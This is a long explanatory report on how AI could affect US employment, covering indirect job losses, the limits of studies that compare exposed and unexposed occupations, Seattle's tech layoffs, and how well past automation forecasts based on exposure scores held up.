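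The same blog post warns that central banks could face a conflict. Higher inflation might lower share prices and strain the financial system, but protecting the financial system could let inflation build up. In early November 2026, traders on the prediction market Kalshi saw a 73.6% chance that the Fed would raise rates in December, according to EconoTimes. The Fed could cut rates in a slump, but would do so more slowly if inflation were still high.

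Governments can also support demand. Bivens recommends larger unemployment benefits, food assistance and child tax credits, and blames budget cuts for much of the slow recovery after 2008. Even if Smith is right that policymakers know what to do, they might not do it in time. The Citrini memo points out that the federal government gets most of its revenue from taxes on people's earnings, so it would collect less just as more people needed help.

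The effect on displaced workers would depend on why share prices fell. If AI turned out to be less capable than investors had hoped, construction workers would lose jobs at data center sites, but fewer office workers would lose theirs to AI. Bivens raises another possibility, that AI could work well but earn little profit because of competition. Layoffs would then continue while owners had less to spend. Consumers would benefit from cheap AI in the long run, but displaced workers might have a few hard years first.

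A recession could also lead firms to automate faster. Greg Rosalsky (2026), in *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?*, cites research on past recessions suggesting that downturns can have this effect, and warns of a double blow to workers. One explanation, from Banerjee and Wang's model, is that AI fees fall along with sales but payroll doesn't, so replacing staff becomes more attractive in a slump.

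Evidence from past recessions may not apply to AI. Factory robots require a large upfront investment, which is hard to finance in a recession, but a firm can subscribe to an AI service without borrowing. A collapse in AI investment could make the service cheaper if it left data centers with spare capacity. But people looking for work in a recession may accept lower pay, which gives firms less reason to replace workers with AI.

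If downturns do speed up automation, delays in supporting demand do more harm. Suppose a restaurant loses a third of its customers in a slump and responds by replacing its cashiers with an AI ordering system. If stimulus payments bring the customers back a year later, the restaurant may rehire its cooks and waiters but keep the ordering system. The cashiers' jobs would not return, even though demand had recovered.

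## What have studies of AI and jobs found, and what could they not detect?

By mid-2026, researchers had found no widespread loss of US jobs to AI, but had found young workers faring worse in the occupations most exposed to it. Nearly all of this research compares more exposed workers, firms or industries with less exposed ones. This comparison can reveal direct job losses but can't measure an indirect loss that affects both groups. It can even make a loss in unexposed jobs look like a gain in exposed ones.

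### The missing intercept

Suppose half of all jobs are exposed to AI. AI lowers employment by 8% in exposed jobs, and employment in unexposed jobs falls by 3% because restaurants and shops lose customers. A researcher who compares the two groups finds a gap of 5 percentage points. If the researcher assumes that AI had no effect on unexposed jobs, they will conclude that total employment fell by 2.5% (5% of half the jobs), when it actually fell by 5.5% (the average of 8% and 3%).

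The same gap can appear when AI destroys no jobs overall, or even creates some:

| Effect of AI | Exposed jobs | Unexposed jobs | Gap | Total implied by the gap | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed jobs disappear too | −8% | −3% | 5 points | −2.5% | −5.5% |
| Unexposed jobs don't change | −5% | 0% | 5 points | −2.5% | −2.5% |
| Everyone displaced finds an unexposed job | −2.5% | +2.5% | 5 points | −2.5% | 0% |
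| Unexposed jobs grow by more than exposed jobs shrink | −2% | +3% | 5 points | −2.5% | +0.5% |

The name "missing intercept" comes from the equation for a straight line:

effect of AI on employment = a + b × exposure

Here exposure is 1 for exposed jobs and 0 for the rest. Comparing the groups gives the slope b, which is −5 points in every row. The intercept a is AI's effect on all jobs, including unexposed ones, and ranges from −3 to +3 points. The effect on total employment is a plus half of b, so calculating it requires knowing a.

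Researchers can see how employment in unexposed jobs changed, but not how much of the change AI caused. If restaurants would have added 4% more staff without AI but added only 1%, the data would show the 1% growth but not the 3 percentage points lost to AI. Interest rates, immigration and an aging population also affect restaurant employment.

The gap understates the total loss when laid-off clerks stop eating out, and overstates it when they take jobs as waiters.

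### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on generative AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The study used ADP payroll records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five equal groups by their exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

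Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

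Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%. Young workers are less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect the total.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than letting more of them go. The losses were largest in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to carry out whole tasks. Employment among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10% lower in occupations with one standard deviation more of this kind of use. Using Claude to help people with their work was not linked to lower employment.

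This pattern fits direct displacement, but the 19% is not a count of lost jobs. It treats growth in less exposed jobs as a guide to what would have happened without AI. Of every 100 young workers in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed groups and 43 were in the others. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47. Two very different accounts fit these figures:

- Without AI, exposed jobs would also have grown by 10%, to about 63. In that case 12 jobs are missing.
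- The four extra people in less exposed jobs would otherwise have worked in exposed ones. In that case exposed jobs would have employed about 55 young people, and AI moved workers without reducing the total.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that workers may have moved to firms outside the sample, and that their results don't establish how much of the change in employment AI caused.

Their sample is also poorly suited to detecting indirect losses. It underrepresents retail, hotels and restaurants, and includes few firms with under ten employees. The main analysis keeps only firms that survived the whole period, so it would miss a café that closed after its regulars lost their jobs. The gap for young workers is similar when closed and new firms are included, but that check concerns exposed jobs and doesn't test for indirect losses at businesses like the café.

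The gap is also much smaller in a large Census Bureau survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 2 points less than in the least exposed fifth, compared with 13 points less in the payroll data. The two sources give nearly the same results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health care and public administration.

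Immigration may explain part of the difference. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates net migration, which affected how many people each survey respondent represents. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted each respondent equally, the survey's gap roughly doubled, to just under 5 points.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have hurt young office workers even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table compares young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms with data going back to 2018.

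| Adjusted for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference, partly because some of the jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction, have low AI exposure. But the measure of interest rate sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, report that a Census Bureau paper by Tucker attributes up to a quarter of a similar decline to interest rate policy.

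Pandemic hiring explains more of the decline. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs had risen about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level, relative to the least exposed jobs. It then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, which leaves about 17 points that pandemic hiring does not explain.

Adjusting for education has the largest effect, cutting the gap in half. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so this adjustment may remove part of AI's effect. It may also remove the effects of problems unrelated to AI, such as pandemic disruption to students' education. With all three adjustments, the margin of error is wide and includes zero.

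Young workers in these jobs also had similar trouble during and after earlier recessions. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Meng and Chen compare 22- to 24-year-olds with 35- to 44-year-olds, in more and less exposed industries. By late 2025, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% relative to these other groups. The same calculation gives falls of 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and 18% for the 2008–2009 recession and its aftermath.

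Generative AI did not cause either of the earlier declines, so it may not have caused this one. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier declines, whereas their employment has held up since 2022. It would be unusual for an ordinary downturn to spare them.

### Danish workers who use chatbots

A more direct approach is to ask workers whether they use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, all in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

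Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot use had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%, and the result was the same for people who used chatbots every day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and let go of workers at about the same rates as other workplaces.

Young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, but firms that had adopted AI did not drive the decline. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the American decline, because if employers were replacing trainees with chatbots, the losses should be largest at firms that use them.

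Still, comparing adopters with non-adopters misses effects that AI has on both groups. Suppose AI lets accountants handle more clients, and the going rate for bookkeeping falls by 3%. Accountants who don't use AI have to accept the lower rate too, so the comparison shows no difference. A firm without AI might also stop hiring because rivals with AI have taken its customers, or because it expects to need fewer people soon. And since every worker in the survey was in an exposed occupation, the study can't show what happened to workers in less exposed ones, such as dishwashers.

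Some of the Danish results suggest that AI had begun to affect competition for jobs. Chatbot users were more likely than other workers to have changed occupations, most often moving into IT support and clerical work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that AI gives people access to expertise they would otherwise lack, which is similar to Hosseini and Lichtinger's argument that it lowers barriers to entry. The Danish study does not measure whether people already in those jobs then faced more competition.

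Makridis and Johnston object that pay in Denmark may respond slowly because collective agreements cover about 82% of workers there, compared with about 12% in the United States. But Humlum and Vestergaard report that most workers in the occupations they studied negotiate pay with their employers every year, and they found no effect even in occupations with flexible pay. A bigger limitation is that the records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much of the work they do now.

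### Gains in exposed industries

Makridis and Johnston reach a more optimistic conclusion in an article on ProMarket, a site run by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. They used records from 2017 to 2024 that cover more than 95% of US employers. They compared industries within each state rather than occupations, because the same industry can employ different kinds of workers in different places. Texas's oil industry, for example, employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers from Oklahoma's.

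By 2024, an industry with one standard deviation more AI exposure had about 10% more output, 3.9% more jobs and 4.8% higher total wages than it would otherwise have had. The job gains came where AI helps people with their work. Where AI can work alone, employment did not change significantly and total wages fell slightly.

These records include new firms and small ones, which the ADP sample mostly misses. Young programmers could therefore have lost jobs at large firms while new firms in the same industry hired other people.

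The study cannot show whether those gains came at other industries' expense. Suppose software firms in a state increase their staff by 4% and its restaurants add none. Now suppose instead that software employment stays flat and restaurants cut 4% of their staff because programmers are spending less. The gap in employment growth is 4 points in both cases. Makridis and Johnston adjust for anything that affects a whole state or a whole industry nationwide, but doing so also removes indirect losses that spread across a state.

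Workers changing jobs could produce the same pattern. The job gains appeared only in states where people change jobs often, which suggests that exposed industries hired some of their new workers away from other employers. Makridis and Johnston acknowledge that they did not study moves between sectors.

The timing also weakens the case that AI caused the gains, because they began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Makridis and Johnston credit earlier business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code. But people and firms also moved between states during the pandemic, and adjusting for national trends would not remove the effect of a boom that favored certain industries in certain states.

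Their figures on pay are more clearly relevant to indirect losses. If wages start at 60% of an industry's output, and output rises 10% while the wage bill rises 4.8%, workers get about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. The labor share then drops from 60% to about 57%. (The article reports a drop of five percentage points, which seems to be a mistake for five percent.) Workers in these industries had more to spend in total, so any drop in spending would have to come from somewhere else.

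### How much job loss could the null results hide?

A study that finds no clear effect may be too imprecise to detect one. Meng and Chen asked how large a loss such studies can rule out. They started from surveys in which Americans reported using generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours as a result. That is about 0.36 hours saved per hour of use.

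Meng and Chen then considered an extreme case in which employers turn all of the saved time into job cuts. In an occupation where people do 10% of their work with AI, employment would fall by about 3.6%. When they re-created a comparison by Yale's Budget Lab that had found no clear decline, the data ruled out only losses above about 3.9%. In a second comparison, employment would fall by 3.5% in the extreme case, and the data ruled out only losses above 4.5%.

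Taken alone, the null results are therefore consistent both with no effect on jobs and with job cuts equal to all the time saved. The second is unlikely, since 85% of chatbot users in the Danish survey said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in their jobs. A third comparison, based on employers' reports, would need a margin of error less than half as large to rule out the second possibility.

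These limits apply only to losses in exposed jobs relative to others. Meng and Chen assume that AI use in exposed jobs doesn't affect the rest of the labor market. If it also eliminated 3% of unexposed jobs, the gap would be unchanged and the total loss could be well above their ceiling. They also note the opposite problem, that displaced workers who move into less exposed jobs widen the measured gap. They chose some of their methods after seeing the results and assume that AI use rises in step with exposure.

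Fixed exposure scores also miss changes that employers make to the jobs themselves. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) analyzed 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025 and scored the tasks in each one. The average exposure of posted jobs rose until early 2022, fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. For the period from the third quarter of 2023 onward, Wang and colleagues attribute 52% of the decline to a shift in hiring toward less exposed kinds of work, and 39% to changes in the tasks within similar jobs. An occupation can therefore keep a high score after employers have dropped many of its exposed tasks. Its employment may then hold up even though AI has taken over much of the old job.

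### What indirect losses would look like

Each channel should leave different traces, but every one of them has another possible cause:

| Channel | What to look for | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Household spending | Restaurants and shops near displaced workers' homes lose sales, then staff | More remote work, or residents moving away |
| Supplier purchases | Cleaners and caterers lose orders from firms that replaced staff with AI, but not from similar firms | The firms are losing customers |
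| Competition from displaced workers | More applicants and slower pay growth in jobs that former office workers can enter | More immigration, or layoffs in other industries |
| Economy-wide demand | Sales and hiring weaken even in places with few exposed workers | Higher interest rates |

Because the channels can offset one another, restaurant employment may barely change while sales and pay fall. Researchers therefore need data on all three from the same places.

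Studies that compare places can capture some indirect job losses. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found weaker employment growth where AI spread faster, but their data predate most use of chatbots and combine direct losses with indirect ones. In more recent data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell most, by about 19%, in the states that used Claude most. Researchers could next check whether waiters and shop assistants in those states also did worse than those elsewhere.

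The closest evidence on suppliers is the fall in freelance spending that Stevens documented. Most of those losses were probably direct, since AI can do much of what the freelancers sold. Stevens also stresses that the results describe individual firms' choices, not the whole labor market. But the same kind of spending records could show whether firms that buy more AI spend less on catering, cleaning and travel, which AI can't replace.

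### Seattle as a test

Seattle is a promising place to look for lost spending because its technology workers are highly paid. *Tech job postings plunge 44% in the Seattle area as competition surges* (Clarridge, 2026) reports that employment in the information sector, which includes much of the tech industry, fell by 12.4% in King County between December 2022 and the third quarter of 2026. Washington State as a whole lost 14,500 of these jobs, which paid an average of $290,455 in 2025, three times the state average.

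Seattle's layoffs can show how strong the spending channel is, even if they can't show how many jobs AI has eliminated. Whether AI caused them doesn't matter for this purpose, because a programmer who loses a job to high interest rates stops eating out just as one replaced by AI would.

Predictions of indirect job losses in the city differ more than tenfold. A study commissioned by the state's technology trade association estimates that each tech job in Washington supports three others through workers' spending and companies' purchases. If losing tech jobs had the opposite effect of adding them, the loss of 14,500 would eliminate about 43,500 other jobs. The earlier calculation, based on take-home pay of $150,000, gives 0.28 local jobs per tech worker, or a loss of about 4,000. A loss of 4,000 jobs spread over nearly four years would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in employment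 in a state with millions of workers.

Clarridge reports that the economist Enrico Moretti expects tech layoffs to hurt other local workers, but the article gives no figures on restaurant or shop employment. As an example of displaced workers competing for other jobs, it describes a person who was laid off twice from tech jobs, applied for about 300 positions, and worked temporarily as a stadium ticket collector.

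Jobs also moved within the area. *Downtown Seattle lost 13,000 jobs in a year* (Cook, 2026) reports that the city lost 18,000 jobs between 2024 and 2025, about 70% of them downtown. Bellevue, across the lake, gained more than 5,300. Some businesses blame a Seattle payroll tax for driving tech companies out. A downtown café could lose its lunch customers to Bellevue and cut jobs even if nobody had become poorer. A study of downtown alone would count those cuts as a loss for the whole area.

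A good test would compare restaurants and shops in neighborhoods where many tech workers live with those in similar neighborhoods where few do. It would cover the whole metropolitan area, so that a move to Bellevue did not count as a loss. It would also need to follow sales for at least a year after the layoffs, because high earners often have savings and severance pay to live on at first.

### The US economy in late 2026

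National figures show a weak market for office jobs and growth almost everywhere else. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. It estimates that the country has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

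The 4.4 million new jobs make very large indirect losses unlikely. Suppose AI caused the whole shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, and the ratio of total to direct losses were 3.5, as it was for Chinese imports. AI would then have eliminated another 3.75 million jobs elsewhere, for a total of 5.25 million. The country had 7.4 million unemployed people in January 2026. If they had filled those 5.25 million jobs, only about 2 million people would have been unemployed, far fewer than in any recent boom. The ratio could be that high only if most of the people who would have held the lost jobs had stopped looking for work.

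A smaller indirect loss could easily go undetected in national job totals. If each missing white-collar job eliminated 0.1 other jobs, the rest of the economy would have added 4.55 million jobs without that loss, instead of 4.4 million. Nobody could spot that difference, especially when much of the growth may come from health care, which depends more on an aging population than on office workers' spending.

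The way employers are cutting back also makes lost spending harder to see. The report's researchers say the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired, which matches the payroll data. When an insurer doesn't hire a graduate, nearby restaurants miss out on a new customer, so their sales grow more slowly but don't drop. Many of these graduates will look for other work, so more competition for those jobs may be the first indirect effect to appear.

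Total demand was strong. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of November 25 (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026). It is therefore unlikely that a national shortage of customers was costing carpenters and waiters their jobs at that point. But part of the growth came from building and equipping data centers, and rising share prices had been supporting consumer spending, so the figure doesn't show how strong demand would be without them.

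Workers were receiving a smaller share of what the economy produced. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This figure is lower than some other estimates of the labor share because it leaves out what self-employed people earn and because gross domestic income includes the cost of replacing worn-out buildings and equipment. Economists would expect such a drop if AI were moving income from workers to owners, but other causes could also produce it. A smaller share also doesn't mean that total pay fell.

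Irwin and Brown mention higher interest rates and the end of heavy pandemic hiring as other possible reasons for the missing white-collar jobs. If fewer immigrants arrive, employment in other kinds of work may also grow slowly, because employers such as restaurants and builders may struggle to fill jobs even when they have plenty of customers. A researcher who looked only at employment could mistake this for an indirect effect of AI.

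Pay can help distinguish the two. A shortage of workers raises pay in restaurants and on building sites, while a loss of customers or an influx of former office workers holds it down. The press coverage listed in the Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* suggests shortages were the stronger force in the fall of 2026. In September, The Wall Street Journal and Marketplace both described a good job market for Americans without college degrees. If displaced office workers crowd into these jobs, pay growth may slow before employment falls.

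## How wrong can a forecast based on exposure scores be?

A forecast based on exposure scores can be wrong about how many jobs disappear, which occupations and places lose them, and when. Earlier forecasts of this kind greatly overstated total losses, at least over the periods researchers have checked. They did somewhat better at ranking occupations. Because of indirect effects, a forecast can also get the total right and still be wrong about who loses work.

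### Frey and Osborne's 47%

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. At an Oxford workshop, they and a group of machine-learning experts labeled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They then used those labels and a statistical model to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations, based on nine job characteristics such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. They counted any occupation with a probability of 0.7 or more as high risk.

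The share of jobs rated at high risk depends heavily on that cutoff. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, found that a cutoff of 0.5 would have put 64% of jobs at high risk, and a cutoff of 0.9 only 31%. Frey and Osborne said they were estimating what technology could do, not how many jobs employers would automate. The Conversation's *Should we believe headlines* (2019) points out that most headlines dropped that distinction.

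Coelli and Borland report that employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4% between 2013 and 2018, compared with 10.9% in the others. The gap is in the direction that Frey and Osborne's scores would suggest, but it is too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Employment in some occupations moved in the opposite direction. Insurance underwriters had the highest risk score, yet their number rose by 16.4% between 2013 and 2021, while the number of recreational therapists, who had the lowest score, fell by 8.9% (ITIF's *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022)).

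*What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, an OECD study of 21 countries, found that employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs over about a decade and by 18% in low-risk ones. Every country gained jobs overall. The risk scores put occupations within countries in the right order but put the countries themselves in the wrong order, since those with more automation risk in 2012 had faster employment growth afterwards.

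### Blinder's offshorable jobs

In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that employers could move 22% to 29% of US jobs abroad. He scored occupations by asking whether the work had to happen in a particular place and whether doing it from a distance would lower its quality. Later studies scored occupations for exposure to AI in much the same way.

Ozimek (*Overboard on Offshore Fears*, 2019) compared Blinder's offshorability scores with a decade of job growth in 414 occupations and found no relationship. Of the 26 occupations that Blinder considered most offshorable, 15 gained jobs and 11 lost them, for a net loss of under 200,000. The next most offshorable group added more than 1.5 million jobs (Marginal Revolution, *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen*, 2019).

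Blinder was right that technology would let people do these jobs from far away. But the share of people working from home rose most in the occupations with the highest offshoring scores, which suggests that employers used the technology to hire remote workers within the United States. Ozimek worked for Upwork, which sells access to remote workers and so had an interest in this conclusion, but the employment figures come from the Census Bureau.

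### Did employers hold back, or did demand grow?

None of these studies estimates how much of the error came from automation that didn't happen and how much came from growth in demand that offset jobs lost to automation. As a rough calculation, if the jobs Frey and Osborne rated high-risk had been due to disappear at an even pace over 20 years, employment in them would have fallen 25% by 2018. It rose 7.4% instead, a miss of about 32 percentage points.

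If demand for these occupations' work had otherwise grown as fast as employment in the rest of the economy, that growth would explain about 8 of the 32 points. The other 24 must come from forecast automation that hadn't happened or from unusually fast growth in demand. For demand to explain the whole miss, it would have had to grow by 43% in five years, about four times as fast as employment elsewhere. So most of the miss probably came from automation that hadn't happened. This estimate assumes an even pace of automation because Frey and Osborne gave no schedule. If automation was expected to start later, the forecast would look less wrong in 2018.

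Even when a machine works, employers have to pay for it, governments have to permit it, and someone has to install and maintain it. A 2022 BLS article found little sign that job losses were accelerating in occupations that writers about automation had named as vulnerable. It gives two other reasons why forecasts can overstate losses. Firms often give workers new tasks when technology takes over old ones, and a job title can cover very different kinds of work. For example, some forecasts counted three million drivers as vulnerable to self-driving trucks, but only 1.7 million drove heavy trucks, and not all of those drove long highway routes.

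Blinder's error is harder to break down because total employment shows only the net change. An occupation could have lost jobs to India while its industry grew and hired more Americans. The rise in remote work at least suggests that employers adopted the technology but used it differently than Blinder feared.

These checks end between 2017 and 2021, so some forecasts may have been early rather than wrong. In 2019, Coelli and Borland objected to classifying accountants as fully automatable, because accounting requires interpretation and interviews. Their argument about interpretation is less convincing in 2026.

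### Do scores at least beat guesswork?

Even if exposure scores can't predict totals, they may show which occupations face the most direct risk. *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections* (Atalay, 2020) offers the best support for this. Frey and Osborne's scores explained 18.5% of the differences in growth between occupations from 2010 to 2019, while offshoring scores explained only 6.5%. The BLS projections, which also consider demand, trade and population, explained 25.6%. Adding Frey and Osborne's scores to the projections raised that to about 34%, so the scores contained information that the government's forecasters had missed.

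Some official projections were also far off. In 2010 the BLS expected the number of telemarketers to grow by 7% over the decade, but it fell by almost half.

Coelli and Borland are less impressed by Frey and Osborne's scores because a simpler method explained more of the differences in employment growth. They sorted jobs into four groups by whether they were routine and whether they were manual. Employment in routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1% between 2013 and 2018, compared with 11% to 12% in the other three groups. This sorting explained 8% of the differences in growth, while the scores alone explained 2%. After jobs were sorted this way, the scores did not reliably explain any more. Atalay used broader occupations and a longer period, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

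Exposure scores do worse at predicting who becomes unemployed. In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) tested them against state records of unemployment benefits from 2010 to 2020. The best single score explained 10.7% of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations, states and months, and Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1%. Twelve scores together explained 29.8%.

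The combined figure may overstate how well the scores predict unemployment. The data contain only about twenty broad occupational groups, so a model with twelve scores can single out a group such as construction, where unemployment is high for reasons unrelated to AI. The weight on each score also comes from fitting the model to known outcomes, which a forecaster doesn't have.

With newer scores, the ranking of occupations also depends on the data source. *Who Uses AI* (2026) repeated a Yale Budget Lab calculation with usage data from Claude's consumer app, and the share of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose from about 16% to 30–36%, depending on when the data were collected. A score can also mean different things for two people in the same occupation. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) notes that younger workers tend to do a narrower set of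 tasks, so AI that covers those tasks leaves them fewer others to move into.

On balance, exposure scores are better than guesswork at ranking jobs by direct risk. It is less clear whether they are better than the rule of thumb that routine office jobs are the most vulnerable.

### A model that turns scores into jobs

In *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, Lennox and Dixon (2026) put exposure scores into a general-equilibrium model of Australia with 45 industries and 97 occupations. The model describes the economy after about two decades, once firms have fully adopted generative AI.

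Each occupation in the model consists of many tasks, and a firm can have each task done by a person, by a person with AI, or by equipment with AI. It chooses the cheapest:

cost of a task = the lowest of w, (w + s) / g and (r + v) / a

Here w is the cost of a person's time, r is the cost of equipment, and s and v are the costs of the AI services that each method uses. The variables g and a measure how much more the person or the equipment gets done with AI. Suppose a task costs $100 by hand. With $5 of AI services, a person gets 1.4 times as much done, so the cost falls to $75. Equipment and AI cost $70 but do only 0.8 times as much, so the task costs $87.50. Automation costs less than the unaided person, but the AI-aided person costs even less, so the firm keeps the person and buys the AI tool.

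The exposure scores determine how often switching a task to AI is worthwhile. An Australian government agency had given every occupation one score for automation and another for augmentation, in which AI helps a worker. Lennox and Dixon let g and a vary randomly from task to task, with small gains common and very large ones rare. They set the averages so that the share of tasks worth switching would equal the occupation's score for a method if AI services were free and that method were the only one available.

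Competition between the methods greatly reduces automation in the model. The average worker's automation score is 38%, but firms automate only 9.1% of tasks and use AI to assist people with another 46.7%. A forecast that treated the automation score as the share of jobs lost would be about four times too high, before considering any indirect effect.

The rest of the economy adjusts as follows:

- **Industries:** Firms need much more equipment, so investment rises from 34.5% to 40.7% of GDP and consumption grows more slowly than output. Mining, manufacturing and commercial construction employ more people. Retail, insurance, government and schools employ fewer.
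- **Pay:** Real wages rise in almost every occupation, most of all in blue-collar work, but labor's share of income falls from 60% to 52.4%.
- **Education:** People choose a qualification and then an occupation that it allows. If an occupation's pay rises by 1% relative to another's, the number of people in it rises by about 2% relative to the other among those with the same qualification. The number who obtain a different qualification responds only a third as strongly.

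Employment falls by as much as 22% in some clerical and sales occupations and rises by as much as 13% in some blue-collar ones. Setting the automation scores beside the results shows where the scores mislead:

| Automation score | Occupations | Lose workers | Gain workers or stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| Below 0.3 | 39 | 6 | 33 |

The model uses exposure scores as inputs, so its agreement with them for high-score occupations doesn't independently prove that the scores work. The exceptions are more informative. All six low-score occupations that shrink in the model are in health or care, including nurses, doctors and childcare workers. In the middle group, scores predict whether an occupation shrinks no better than chance.

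Nurses have lower scores than engineers for both automation and augmentation, yet the model has 14,400 fewer nurses and 47,400 more engineers. AI saves labor in both occupations, and general economic growth adds similar numbers of jobs to each. The difference comes from a shift in production toward investment and exports, which adds about 56,500 engineering jobs and removes about 54,400 nursing jobs.

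The loss of nursing jobs may not be realistic. Households in the model don't spend a larger share of their income on health care as they get richer, though many real households probably would. The example still shows that an occupation's customers can matter more than its tasks.

### What other forecasts assume

Lennox and Dixon's GDP gain of 29.8%, about 1.3% a year, is near the top of the range of estimates. They cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by 0.66% over a decade, and Aghion and Bunel's of about 0.7% a year. The OECD expects 0.4% to 1.3% a year in the United States and Britain. Acemoglu adds up the direct savings on each task, whereas about two-thirds of Lennox and Dixon's gain for Australia comes from extra equipment and buildings and from shifts between industries. The OECD caps adoption at 80%, while Lennox and Dixon let firms use AI wherever it is profitable.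 A World Trade Organization study fixes the amount of automation in advance instead of letting firms choose.

Models that do describe employment differ mainly in what they assume about it:

| Model | How total employment is determined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lennox and Dixon | Pay adjusts until everyone has a job | No change, by assumption |
| Carpena and Galle | More people work when pay rises | Rises |
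| Fornaro and Wolf | The central bank's response decides it | Between −13% and no change |

In the first two models, weak spending can't cause unemployment, so neither can test whether AI would cause unemployment this way. Lennox and Dixon's results can help show which occupations would grow or shrink, but not how many jobs would be lost in total. Even their estimate of the GDP gain ranges from 18% to 46% across their checks, depending mostly on how many tasks get a very large boost from AI.

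### One metro area, three forecasts

Suppose a metro area has 100,000 jobs, and firms with 20,000 of those jobs use AI to replace 4,000 workers. A forecast based on exposure scores would count only those 4,000 lost jobs, all in high-score occupations. The table adds the indirect effects, using the illustrative figures for suppliers and household spending from earlier sections. Negative numbers are jobs gained.

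| | Offsetting | Neutral | Amplifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales growth at firms that use AI | 18% | 6% | 0% |
| What happens to displaced workers | All soon find work at 10% less pay | Two-thirds find work at 10% less pay, and the rest have no income | They took home $150,000 each, and none finds work for a year |
| Direct losses | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| New jobs at the same firms | −2,880 | −960 | 0 |
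| Jobs lost at suppliers | −90 | 710 | 1,100 |
| Jobs lost in local services | 40 | 160 | 1,110 |
| **Total jobs lost** | **1,070** | **3,910** | **6,210** |
| **Of these, in low-score occupations** | **−50** | **870** | **2,210** |

The calculation assumes that all the suppliers are local, that their jobs and those in local services have low exposure scores, and that the firms' owners and customers live elsewhere. It leaves out later rounds of spending cuts. Applying the ratio of 3.5 from the study of Chinese imports would give 14,000 lost jobs, but that ratio is probably too high for AI.

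In the neutral case, the exposure-based forecast of total losses is almost exactly right, but 870 of the losses are among cleaners, caterers, waiters and other low-score workers who were expected to be safe. Competition for jobs could shift more of the losses to them. If 1,000 former office workers took jobs that low-score workers would otherwise have had, the total would stay at 3,910, but low-score workers would bear 1,870 of the losses. Many low-score workers are poorly paid. In all five versions of an exposure index that Mouchel and colleagues compared, the lowest-paid fifth of workers scored well below the next fifth.

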